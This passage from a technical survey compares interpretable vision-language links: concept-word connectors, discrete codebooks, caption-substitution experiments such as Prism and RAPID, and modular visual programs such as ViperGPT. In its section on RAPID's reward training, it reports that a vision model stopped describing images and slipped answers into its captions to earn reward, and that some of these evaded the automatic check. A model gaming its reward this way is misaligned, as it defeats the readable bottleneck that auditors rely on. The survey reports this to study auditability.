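| LLaMA-3-8B | MLP | 63.24 | 55.66 | 87.1 | 1,736 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | LangBridge | 64.00 | 56.55 | 87.7 | 1,775 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MLP | 62.70 | 57.83 | 88.4 | 1,939 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LangBridge | 62.88 | 57.81 | 88.3 | 1,874 | 73.8 |

These baselines are much stronger than VISTA's, and the constraint made little difference. Liao and colleagues used a different learning rate for each connector in the first stage of training, so differences of a point or less could come from tuning. The reason for ALIGN's much larger gain is uncertain, but word vectors may suit documents better than they suit photographs because documents consist mostly of words.

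### Whether anyone can read the weights

There is little evidence that a list of weighted words is readable enough for an auditor to use. Masry and colleagues averaged the weights over all patches of 100 document images and found that no word had an average weight above 0.0118. They concluded that the weights are spread over many words, but an average over patches can't establish this. If each of 1,000 patches put all its weight on a different word, every patch would be perfectly readable, yet no word's average would exceed 0.001.

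Their examples of individual patches are more worrying, because blank white areas got high weights for commas and periods. Masry and colleagues suggest that punctuation and white space both act as separators. Whatever the reason, an auditor who takes "comma" literally at this link can mistake blank paper, one of the most common things on a page, for punctuation. Training allows this because it also adjusts the language model, which can learn to treat a certain mixture of commas and periods as empty space.

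Another problem is that many different lists of weights produce exactly the same token, because each list has 128,000 weights and the token has only a few thousand coordinates. Two auditors could therefore read different words for the same patch, and both readings would be consistent with the token the language model receives. Allowing only a few words per patch would reduce this ambiguity but lower accuracy by an unknown amount.

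LangBridge offers some indirect evidence that the weights have a shared meaning. Liao and colleagues trained a connector with a small Qwen model, then attached it to LLaMA-3-8B and applied the same weights to LLaMA's word vectors. After the usual second stage of training, the model scored 64.1 percent on GQA, slightly above the 63.2 percent of an MLP trained with LLaMA from the start. On Qwen2.5-14B, a transferred connector matched the MLP on GQA but was two points behind on MMBench. If the weights depended on the peculiarities of one model's word vectors, they should transfer badly. But the second stage could have compensated for a poor transfer, and without a control that skipped the first stage, it is hard to know how much the transferred weights contributed. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the weights to tell what was in an image.

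### Discrete codes and how many bits they need

Some models replace each patch vector with entries from a numbered list, called a codebook. This makes the link discrete, like text, and puts a firm limit on how much information it carries. With L codebooks of C entries each, the limit per patch is

B = L log₂ C

bits. A codebook of 16,384 entries provides 14 bits. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, measured how accuracy depends on this limit. They trained models with the same encoder, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model and the same training setup, and changed only the coding.

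They compared three ways of using several codebooks. Residual coding approximates the vector with an entry from one codebook, then uses each further codebook to approximate what is left over. Product coding cuts the vector into pieces and codes each piece separately. Factorized coding, their own method, projects the whole vector in several different ways and codes each projection. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks.

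| Bits per patch | Residual | Product | Factorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 59.8 | 57.5 | – |
| 56 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 112 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| 224 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

A single codebook with 14 bits scored 51.2, and the original continuous vectors scored 64.6. Factorized coding scored 0.7 points higher than the continuous vectors. That lead is too small to show that discreteness helps, but it does show that a discrete link need not reduce accuracy. Limiting the number of bits hurt text reading most. On OCRBench, which is scored out of 1,000, the single codebook with 14 bits scored 367, factorized coding with 224 bits scored 663, and continuous vectors scored 676. Raising the limit from 14 to 112 bits also improved scores for two other encoders, by 22 and 9 points.

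Zou and colleagues also found that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what a link preserves. They ran residual coding with eight codebooks, then tested two 56-bit versions that each kept every second codebook. The version without the first, coarsest codebook had a reconstruction error of 0.246, compared with 0.028 for the other, yet it scored slightly higher on the benchmarks (60.7 against 59.3). VISTA's added loss is also a reconstruction error. A low value means that the features account for most of a token's size, but the small remainder could still hold details needed to answer a question.

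A discrete code can resemble text without being interpretable. Its codebook entries have no names, and the language model learns a new vector for each one from scratch. The 224-bit version has 16 codebooks, with more than 262,000 entries in total to name. Researchers could collect the patches that share an entry and look for a common theme, as they do with sparse features, but the training doesn't encourage entries to stand for single concepts. Discrete codes do limit leakage, as yes-or-no concepts do.

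The results from Zou and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how many words fully readable tokens would require. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, so one word per patch would be close to the 14-bit limit, where the average score was 13 points below that of continuous vectors. Coming within a point of continuous vectors took 112 bits, equivalent to six or seven words per patch. For an image of 256 patches, that is about 1,700 words, far more than anyone would read to check a single answer. The actual number could differ, because words may be more or less efficient than learned codes and neighboring patches often repeat each other.

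## Substitution experiments that replace the image with a text description

A description usually needs far fewer words to answer a single question than to preserve a whole image. To measure how much accuracy is lost when a short text replaces the image, researchers have one model describe the image and a second model answer the question using only the description. The description is then a hard bottleneck that anyone can read.

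These experiments usually measure the difference in accuracy between a pair of models, one that describes the image and one that answers from the description, and an end-to-end model that answers from the image. A stronger second model can hide what the description loses, so the cleanest comparison uses the same model to write the description and to answer from it.

The result also depends on whether the describer is given the question. For the kitchen photograph, a general description might be "a red apple on a white table, with a green apple on the counter behind". A describer that is given the question, "What color is the apple on the white table?", can write "the apple on the white table is red", and the second model only has to copy the last word. A good score then shows mainly that the describer can answer the question, which an end-to-end model can do too. It is weak evidence that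 text can carry what a separate reasoner needs. A general description is a harder test because the describer has to choose what to record without seeing the question.

### Prism

The experiment took its current form in 2024, when Qiao, Duan and colleagues used it in *Prism* to measure perception and reasoning separately. Their describer receives either a fixed, general instruction or that instruction plus an addition the answering model writes after reading the question. In the second case, the describer receives guidance on what to look for but not the question itself. They tested 15 describers on MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the image, and had GPT-3.5 answer from the descriptions. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the describers.

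| Describer | General description | Question-specific description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4v | 43.9 | 47.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (7B) | 34.3 | 38.1 |

All 15 models scored higher with question-specific instructions, by 0.6 to 6.1 points. GPT-4o gained 10 points on questions about fine detail and 3.2 on questions about the scene as a whole, which suggests that general descriptions mostly leave out fine detail. The absolute scores are somewhat low. GPT-3.5 often declined to answer when a description lacked the necessary facts, and Qiao and colleagues counted each refusal as an error.

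When GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and answered from them, it scored 61 percent, against 61.6 percent from the images. This comparison is close to ideal because the same model reasons in both conditions. However, the descriptions were probably question-specific, and a random guess replaced each refusal. When GPT-3.5 answered from the descriptions instead, GPT-4o and InternVL-Chat-v1.5 scored lower than they had by answering from the images themselves, while most of the smaller models scored higher. Whether it helps to separate description from reasoning therefore depends heavily on which model is the better reasoner.

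### RAPID and the tentative answer

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to exploit that dependence in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*. Their system, RAPID, attaches a vision-language model to a text-only reasoner that users can replace when a better one appears. They compared six kinds of text that the vision model might pass to the reasoner.

| Text passed to the reasoner | Written with the question in view | Contains the vision model's own answer |
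|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – |
| General caption | No | No |
| Question-specific caption | Yes | Not intentionally |
| Tentative solution | Yes | Yes |
| General caption and tentative solution | Solution only | Yes |
| Question-specific caption and tentative solution | Yes | Yes |

The empty text is a control for how well the reasoner does from the question alone. The vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 42.0 percent on seven mathematics and science benchmarks when it answered directly from the images. With Qwen3-8B as the reasoner, the general caption with a tentative solution scored highest, at about 49 percent, and the question-specific caption with a tentative solution scored 47.5 percent. General captions beat question-specific ones, the opposite of Prism's result. Gou and colleagues suggest that this is because the vision model had much more training in ordinary captioning.

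The tentative solution passes the vision model's reasoning through the interface, since it contains the answer the end-to-end model would have given, with its working. The reasoner is prompted to ignore the solution if it is wrong, but to repeat it if there isn't enough evidence against it. A reasoner that got nothing from the caption could therefore match the end-to-end model just by following instructions. The bottleneck is still hard by definition, because all the information passes through readable text. But an auditor would be reading a conclusion that the vision model reached from unlabeled visual tokens, next to a caption that may not have contributed to that conclusion.

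Most of RAPID's gain comes from the better reasoner. Splitting the task raised accuracy on MathVision, a set of competition-style problems, from 25.8 to 40.4 percent, but left MathVista, another mathematics benchmark, at about 70. As a control, Gou and colleagues had one trained vision-language model write the text and then answer with the image still available. It averaged 46.1 percent, compared with 44.7 when it answered directly. Having Qwen3-8B answer instead raised the average to 53.2, so about 7 of the 8.5 points came with the change of reasoner.

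Stronger reasoners raised the averages further. These figures are for vision models without RAPID's training.

| Vision model | Answers from the image | Text to Qwen3-8B | Text to GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 44.6 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 44.5 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 43.9 | 48.5 | 52.3 |

On MathVista, though, all three models were more accurate with the image than with a text description, and the 120-billion-parameter reasoner didn't close the gap of 2 to 3 points. A better reasoner can't recover what the text leaves out. The gains from using a larger reasoner also shrink as its size increases. RAPID's trained 7-billion-parameter describer reached 51.0 percent accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter reasoner, 53.2 with 8 billion and 53.6 with 14 billion.

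End-to-end models can use newer language models too. Keye-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, both built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 58.6 and 60.3 percent on the same benchmarks, 5 to 7 points above the 53.2 percent RAPID averaged with Qwen3-8B as its reasoner. The developers of the two end-to-end models trained them on hundreds of billions of tokens, so RAPID's use of text may not account for the whole gap. But RAPID's lead over the original Qwen2.5-VL is not evidence that text links perception to reasoning better than visual tokens do.

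### Rewarding descriptions for correct answers

Gou and colleagues then trained the vision model to write more useful captions. For each training question it writes four, and a text-only reasoner answers from each caption without a tentative solution. The reward for caption i is

R_i = r_i − 0.1 · r_i · m_i

where r_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and m_i is 1 if the text contains no description of the image and 0 otherwise. Training makes captions more likely if their reward is above the average of the four and less likely if it is below.

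The second term is included because, without it, the vision model soon stopped describing the image and solved the problem instead. Joint training causes the same kind of leakage in concept bottleneck models, but here anyone who reads the text can see the leak, unlike a code hidden in the decimals of a concept score.

The penalty raised average accuracy from 52.2 to 53.2 percent, but captions can still contain answers. When Gou and colleagues penalized any sign of a solution, accuracy fell to 51.1 percent. A natural caption for a clock showing 3:15 already contains the answer if the question asks for the time. In a manual check of 400 texts from the trained model, 19 were not real descriptions, and the automatic test had accepted 5 of them. One began by describing the image, then derived the circumference of a circle.

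Training also filled gaps in the descriptions. One question shows a chart of fuel use for five cars and asks how many gallons an Xtam would burn in a year at 4,250 motorway miles a month. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter describer listed every car's top speed and price but no fuel figures, so no reasoner could have worked out the answer. After training, it listed 33 miles per gallon for the Xtam. Over 51,000 miles a year, that gives about 1,545 gallons, and the nearest option is 1,500. An answer of exactly 1,500 requires 34 miles per gallon, so the describer may have misread the bar slightly. An auditor with the chart could immediately see that the first description left out the fuel figures, but such an omission would be much harder to spot in 256 unlabeled vectors.

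Training with a stronger reasoner made the descriptions worse. When Qwen3-8B supplied the rewards, captions averaged 153 tokens and final accuracy was 51.1 percent. With a weaker reasoner, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, captions averaged 654 tokens and accuracy was 53.2 percent. Gou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B could succeed with terse captions and so rewarded captions that left out details. They also tried forcing the captions to be longer, but the published scores for the long and short versions are identical on all seven benchmarks. That looks like a copying error, so the effect of length alone remains unclear.

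### Tasks where descriptions did better than images

Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, ran the harder test, which uses general descriptions. Their main task was the Bongard problem, a puzzle in which six images follow a rule, six others break it, and the solver must classify one more. The rule might be "a group photo at a wedding reception". In their method, componential analysis, a model describes each of the 13 photographs separately, with no information about the puzzle. A model then uses the 13 descriptions to infer the rule and classify the last image. They compared this with giving the model all the images at once, and with having it write down a rule from 12 images before applying it to the last. The table shows accuracy in percent.

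| Benchmark and model | All images at once | Rule first, then last image | Descriptions only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-OpenWorld, GPT-4o | 80.0 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld, Gemini 2.0 | 82.2 | 86.8 | 93.6 | 91.0 |
| Bongard-HOI, GPT-4o | 68.5 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 91.4 |
| Bongard-HOI, Gemini 2.0 | 50.8 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 91.4 |

In every comparison, the same model scored higher when it reasoned from text descriptions than from the images, probably partly because the models handled 13 images in one prompt badly. With the images, Gemini scored 50.8 percent on Bongard-HOI, which tests concepts about how people interact with objects. That is about what guessing would give. Models also improved when they wrote down a rule first while still seeing the images, which suggests that working in stages accounts for some of the gain. The description method also runs the model 14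 times instead of once.

Accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the descriptions. Llama-Vision-11B scored 53.4 percent on Bongard-OpenWorld with its own descriptions and 84.2 percent with GPT-4o's. Text-only models given GPT-4o's descriptions did as well as the best vision-language models. Phi-4 scored 92.0 percent and Qwen2.5-14B scored 93.0 percent. For these puzzles, a general description by a strong model evidently contains nearly everything a solver needs.

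Vaishnav and Tammet ran a similar test on Winoground, where a model must match two images with two captions that differ only subtly. Using Gemini 2.0's descriptions of the images, GPT-4o got every match right on 52.0 percent of items, compared with 50.75 percent for an earlier method that used the images themselves. The two methods rely on different models, so the 1.25-point lead is weak evidence about how well text works as a link between perception and reasoning.

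In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) found that replacing images with captions helped most on spatial questions, where one would expect text to do worst. Their images show rendered everyday objects on plain backgrounds, each in one of four corners. Qwen2.5-VL-7B captioned every image, then answered from its own captions. This raised accuracy by an average of 18.3 points on tasks about location and 3.5 points on tasks about object category. In the simplest location tasks, accuracy rose from 44.3 to 73.0 percent.

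The prompt for the captions asked for each object's category and location, the two properties that the tasks tested, so the captions were not fully general. Putting locations into words also lost no precision, because "top left" exactly identifies one of the four corners. The result shows that the model could extract a location from its visual tokens and state it, yet often failed to use it when answering directly. Weng and colleagues attribute this to poor step-by-step reasoning. They also say that the model's own captions worked about as well as true ones, but on those simple location tasks the model scored 99.3 percent with true captions, 26 points more than with its own.

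GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, the strongest describers in these tests, are now old models. Newer models may compare 13 images directly without difficulty, which would shrink the advantage of descriptions. They may also write descriptions that lose less of the image's information.

### Adding a description without removing the image

A description is an aid, not a bottleneck, if the reasoner still receives the image. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) presents its experiment as separating perception from reasoning. The experiment uses puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where a solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. A vision-language model first describes each image separately, so the descriptions can't reveal a rule that depends on comparing images. The same model then solves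 the puzzle, but according to the paper's formal definition, it receives each image together with its description at this second stage.

| Benchmark | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small colored grids) | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO (line drawings) | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE (which objects activate a board) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ACRE rose to 82.5 percent when it answered using descriptions written by GPT-4o, within 11 points of the 93.0 percent that GPT-4o reached from the images alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception, not reasoning, limits these models. They also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of tasks and classified each failure by its earliest mistake. On 50 Mini-ARC tasks, descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 because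 some puzzles that had failed at perception now failed at reasoning.

They argue that any gain with the same model must come from easier perception. This is too strong, because the two-stage version also generates more text and handles the images one by one before combining them. LLaVA models of that generation were designed for one image at a time, so Vaishnav and Tammet gave theirs the full 13-image puzzles only as descriptions. LLaVA-1.5's 22 percent may therefore reflect trouble with several images at once as much as trouble with any one of them.

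Weng and colleagues tested captions with and without the images and found that accuracy was lower when the images were included. On the simplest location tasks, captions alone raised accuracy by 28.7 points, while captions interleaved with the images raised it by 10.2. On tasks where the model had to pick out an object of a given category from among distractors, captions alone raised accuracy by 22 points, but captions with images lowered it slightly. They suggest that the visual tokens compete with the text for the model's attention. Including the image also makes auditing harder, because the model can draw on the image directly, so a correct description doesn't show where the answer came from.

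### Smaller describers and smaller reasoners

In a two-stage system, either part can be made smaller without changing the other. Qiao and colleagues found that the size of the describer's language model made little difference. LLaVA-v1.5 with 13 billion parameters described images no better than the 7-billion version, and they concluded that a small describer works well with a large reasoner.

*Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) tested much smaller models and found otherwise. It trained vision-language models with the same vision encoder and with Qwen3 language models of 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, then used them as describers in the Prism design. One fixed model wrote all the question-specific instructions, so differences in that step couldn't affect the results. Shrinking the describer from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 points on tasks like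 those in its training data and by 7 points on MMStar. Shrinking the reasoner also lowered accuracy considerably, but on many tasks, including some meant to test reasoning, shrinking the describer lowered it at least as much. Since the encoder never changed, the describer's losses must come from the smaller language model being worse at extracting visual information and putting it into words.

The two findings are compatible if description improves quickly with model size and then levels off. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a table that suggests this pattern. A text-only reasoner with 8 billion parameters answered questions from a collection of about 39,000 visual reasoning problems, using captions from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

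| Captioner size | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner's accuracy | 66.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

Tu and colleagues take the scores above 75 percent as evidence that good captions can replace images. But the captioner received the question, and their paper gives no score for answering these problems from the images, or from the questions alone. The table therefore shows that better captions help, but not how close they come to replacing the image.

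Tu and colleagues use captions only during training and don't recommend replacing the image with them. They add a loss that penalizes differences between the model's answer probabilities given the image and those given the caption. This constraint is soft, and the trained model answers from the image without writing a caption, so an auditor has nothing to read. Combined with reinforcement learning, the added loss raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 6.0 points on mathematics benchmarks and 2.4 points on general reasoning.

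For small models, separating perception from reasoning can by itself lower accuracy. The table compares arrangements from Endo and Yeung-Levy that use a vision-language model with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. In the last three rows, the vision-language model passes text to a 4-billion-parameter reasoner.

| Arrangement | Familiar tasks | MMStar |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 76.8 | 40.9 |
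| Split, no further training | 69.4 | 39.4 |
| Split, with caption training and step-by-step reasoning | 80.0 | 49.0 |
| Split, with extraction training as well | 85.3 | 52.6 |

Without further training, the split lost 7.4 points on familiar tasks despite the larger reasoner. Extraction training, which teaches the describer to pick out details relevant to a question, more than made up for this loss. But the gain is harder to interpret because of how Endo and Yeung-Levy produced the training texts. They turned each question and its correct answer into a statement, then asked a larger, 8-billion-parameter model to describe the image with emphasis on details relevant to that statement. From these texts, the small describer may have learned to extract more relevant detail from the image, to put the answer in the description, or both. The end-to-end model received no comparable training from the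 larger model.

### Whether text discards spatial detail

Some visual facts are easy to see but hard to put into words, such as whether two line segments cross, whether two shapes are congruent or which regions of a drawing connect. In *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of reasoning in language can fix failures on such tasks. They think a model that encodes the image once and reasons afterwards has already lost the evidence, because training aligns its visual representation with text and so favors what is easy to express in words. They want models to reason while they process the image, going back to the pixels as questions arise.

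They formalize the loss as a distance. Let z* be an ideal representation that keeps exactly the spatial information the task needs, and let z̃ be the best reconstruction of the visual features from the tokens that reach the language model. Then

‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ε_enc + ε_proj

where ε_enc is the error of the vision encoder and ε_proj is what the connector loses. If small changes in the representation cause only small changes in the answer, the error in the answer is at most a constant times this sum.

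An upper limit on error can't show that the error is large. Gao and colleagues add that if two images with different answers end up with the same representation, the model must get at least one of them wrong. That is true, but how often real connectors merge such images is an empirical question, and Li and colleagues' measurements of ordinary connectors gave mixed results. The argument is stronger against captions than against the visual tokens it targets, because a hundred-word caption can't record the path of every line in a drawing, while a few hundred long vectors might.

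Gao and colleagues support the argument with the Turing Eye Test, a set of tasks designed to be hard to put into words. Asking models to reason step by step, or giving them worked examples, often helped little. This is good evidence that more text doesn't fix a perceptual failure, but it doesn't show that the connector is at fault, since the encoder may have missed the detail.

Weng and colleagues' success with locations probably doesn't contradict this argument, because the locations were just four corners, and Gao and colleagues list coarse layout among the things that words preserve. Bongard-LOGO, which uses line drawings, is closer to the disputed kind of task. Descriptions helped there, but the model also had the images, so the result can't show that words were enough. Vaishnav and Tammet expect their method to work less well for geometric and topological rules.

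The better reply is that the failures may come from training rather than from the order of perception and reasoning. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 other tasks of the same general kind, without changing the sequence of encoder, connector and language model. It then scored 78.7 percent on the simplest location tasks directly from the images, up from the 73.0 percent it had reached using its own captions. On the hardest location tasks, fine-tuning added 44.3 points, while self-captioning added 17.3. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) reached a similar conclusion before the position paper appeared. They added a training objective that reorganizes a model's visual representations to make images easier for it to compare, and they describe the bottleneck as a solvable problem of aligning vision and language. Neither result covers crossing lines or connected regions, where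 Gao and colleagues' case is strongest.

Both replies defend end-to-end models, but fine geometry remains hard to describe in a caption. The original Bongard problems of 1970, which use abstract drawings instead of photographs, often depend on such geometry. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) argues that solving them takes both the broad conceptual knowledge of a vision-language model and a precision more typical of programs, and it combines the two. A program can compare two angles to a tenth of a degree, but only if something has first measured them correctly in the image.

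## Component studies of systems that reason with programs and scene graphs

The easiest way to give a program correct facts about an image is to choose simple images. Yi and colleagues used such images in 2018 for neural-symbolic visual question answering, in which neural networks process the image and the question and an ordinary program does the reasoning. As Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) summarize the design in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, one part of the system turns the image into a table of objects with their attributes and positions, and another turns the question into a sequence of operations that run on the table. The operations have no access to the image, so this is a hard bottleneck. The system answered nearly every question correctly on CLEVR's artificial scenes.

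CLEVR suits this design unusually well. Each object has one of three shapes, eight colors, two sizes and two materials, so 96 descriptions cover everything about an object that a question can involve, except its position. The table is therefore sufficient in the sense of the Markovian assumption, and the objects are easy to tell apart. The reasoning is also limited, and the CLEVR system that Eiter and colleagues use needs only 72 logical rules. GQA's photographs are much harder to tabulate, and its questions have 1,878 possible answers.

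The same paper contains a small error that anyone can find by reading the program, which illustrates how readable programs help auditors. Eiter and colleagues translate "Is there a small green cube in the scene?" into steps that keep the small objects, then the green ones, then the cubes, and then require that only one object remains. The last step is wrong because the question is only whether such a cube exists. Their sample scene lists two small green cubes, so the rules as printed would give no answer.

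### Programs that call vision models

Two systems from 2023, VisProg by Gupta and Kembhavi and ViperGPT by Surís, Menon and Vondrick, replaced the fixed table with calls to pretrained models. In ViperGPT, a language model receives the question and a description of available Python functions, then writes a short program. For "How many black cats are in the image?", the program uses a detector to find every cat and an image-text matching model to check whether each one is black, then counts those that pass. Other functions estimate depth, query the vision-language model BLIP-2, or retrieve background knowledge from a text-only language model.

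VisProg works in much the same way. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces a VisProg program that had to determine whether either the laptop or the chair in a photograph was plastic. The program answered no, but the correct answer was yes.

| Step | What an auditor can inspect | What stays inside a module |
|---|---|---|
| Find the laptop and the chair | The two boxes | Why the detector chose them |
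| Cut out both regions | The cropped pictures | Nothing |
| Ask whether the laptop is plastic | The question and the scores: "no" 0.69, "yes" 0.30 | How the model judged the material |
| Ask whether the chair is plastic | The question and the answer | How the model judged the material |
| Combine the answers with "or" | The rule and its result, "no" | Nothing |

An auditor can quickly trace the mistake to the model's judgment of the laptop's material but can't find out why the model got it wrong, because the link between vision and language is unlabeled, as in any other end-to-end model. The program shows the plan but not how the model interprets the image, so its value for auditing depends on how finely it divides the question. In the extreme case, a one-line program passes the whole question to BLIP-2 and returns its answer.

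### Where ViperGPT's accuracy came from

ViperGPT scored higher than BLIP-2 on GQA and on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions require outside knowledge. Since BLIP-2 is one of ViperGPT's modules, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, asked how much the rest of the system contributed. They compared three arrangements, all using the same BLIP-2 model:

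- *End-to-end*: BLIP-2 receives the image and the question and answers directly.
- *Modular*: ViperGPT writes and runs a program that can call five neural modules, including BLIP-2.
- *Prompting*: a text-only language model puts follow-up questions to BLIP-2 in plain English, one at a time, and then answers the original question.

The original ViperGPT evaluation used modules chosen separately for each benchmark. Khandelwal and colleagues instead made every module available for every benchmark, a setting they call "task-agnostic". ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 then shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1 on GQA, and its 11.1-point lead on OK-VQA became a 3.6-point deficit. On average, an 8.7-point lead became a 0.8-point deficit.

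They attribute ViperGPT's original lead over BLIP-2 to the choice of modules for each task. That is plausible, but the task-specific prompts may also have mattered. They couldn't rerun the original version because those prompts were not public. The baseline scores also explain some of the lead. BLIP-2 scored 41.9 on GQA and 40.8 on OK-VQA under ViperGPT's settings, but its developers reported 44.7 and 45.9. Against those higher scores, ViperGPT's average lead falls from 8.7 points to 4.7.

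Khandelwal and colleagues then removed modules. They used a language model to check whether each open-ended answer meant the same as the reference answer, so the scores in the table are higher than those above. The last two columns show results on multiple-choice tests. The "only BLIP-2" row shows the better result from two prompts on each benchmark.

| Arrangement | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA (choices) | ScienceQA (choices) |
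|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| Prompting | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

On open-ended questions, BLIP-2 alone did about as well as the full ViperGPT system. ViperGPT's one large advantage, on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, probably has little to do with programs. BLIP-2 scored 26.2 percent there, about what guessing among four options would give, although it answered 63.5 percent of the open-ended questions correctly. Its prompt didn't list the options, and the researchers counted the option it was most likely to generate as its answer. ViperGPT's code-writing model received the list, and another language model matched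 the output to the nearest option.

Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept 84 percent of its average open-ended score, which Khandelwal and colleagues interpret as robustness. Under the benchmarks' own scoring rules, however, accuracy fell from 37.2 to 7.7 percent on OK-VQA and from 39.5 to 4.9 percent on A-OKVQA. The remaining modules also include a language model that can produce a guess from the question alone, and the study had no control without the image. The 84 percent is therefore weak evidence that other vision modules made up for the loss of BLIP-2.

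With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95 percent of the full system's score on open-ended questions and did better on both multiple-choice tests. Khandelwal and colleagues found that its programs often just called BLIP-2 once. The prompting method, which uses plain-English sub-questions instead of code, reached 92 percent of the BLIP-2-only version's score on GQA, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, and beat it by 4 and 17 points on the multiple-choice tests. Such sub-questions are at least as easy to read as Python, so a readable decomposition didn't require code on these benchmarks.

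Generated programs can also fail to run. On open-ended questions, between 1 and 4 percent of the full system's programs crashed. On ScienceQA, 18 percent crashed and another 3 percent weren't valid Python. These failures are at least obvious to an auditor, unlike a wrong answer stated confidently.

Every claim that a readable structure raised accuracy needs a comparison with the system's strongest component working alone under equal conditions. Without that comparison, readers may credit the structure with a gain that came from that component. Most of RAPID's gain from captions similarly came from a better reasoner.

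### Newer systems and their baselines

#### Training the modules inside a program

VisProg keeps only the detector's best box and the vision-language model's best answer. These all-or-nothing choices prevent an error in the final answer from adjusting the modules by the usual gradient methods. Wan and colleagues keep all the candidates with their probabilities. The probability of an answer a to a sub-question is then

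P(a) = Σ_k P(a | crop k) · P(crop k)

where the sum covers the candidate boxes. Logical operations also become arithmetic. If two conditions have probabilities p₁ and p₂, "either one" has probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The correct final answer can now train both the detector and the vision-language model, without labels for the steps between.

With BLIP as the vision-language model, training raised accuracy over the same untrained program by 3.7 points on GQA, 7.6 on NLVRv2 (true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs) and 20.0 on questions about Open Images photographs. A separate experiment includes an end-to-end baseline, using the two-billion-parameter model InternVL1.5 both to answer directly and as a module in VisProg. The trained versions learned only from GQA.

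| Arrangement | GQA | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, no further training | 63.2 | 41.0 |
| End-to-end, trained | 64.6 | 42.7 |
| Program, no further training | 56.3 | 40.6 |
| Program, modules trained inside it | 58.0 | 44.7 |

The program lowers accuracy on GQA by almost 7 points, and training barely narrows the gap. On Open Images, the trained program scores 2 points higher than the end-to-end trained model. Putting the end-to-end trained model into the program gave 43.5 percent, so both the program and training inside it seem to help a little. Wan and colleagues suggest that cropped regions and short sub-questions differ less between datasets than whole photographs and full questions. If so, a program could lower accuracy on familiar data and raise it by less on unfamiliar data, but a 2-point gain on one dataset is weak evidence for that.

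Training on final answers alone also has a drawback for auditors, because a module could learn a false intermediate answer that yields a correct final one, much as concept scores can drift under joint training. In the laptop example, training correctly raised the score for "yes, the laptop is plastic" from 0.30 to 0.99. But the final answer to an "either" question is yes even if only one of the two objects is plastic, and the training data doesn't specify which. Wan and colleagues checked 100 examples per dataset by hand and traced most wrong answers to the vision models and very few to the programs. They didn't report how often a correct answer relied on a wrong step.

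#### Searching for a rule

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses programs in a three-stage method to find the rule that separates one set of images from another.

1. A vision-language model proposes relevant objects, properties and actions, such as "candles", "colorful" and "blow".
2. The same model describes each image using only those words.
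3. A search algorithm tries logical combinations of the words for up to ten seconds and keeps the rule that fits the examples best.

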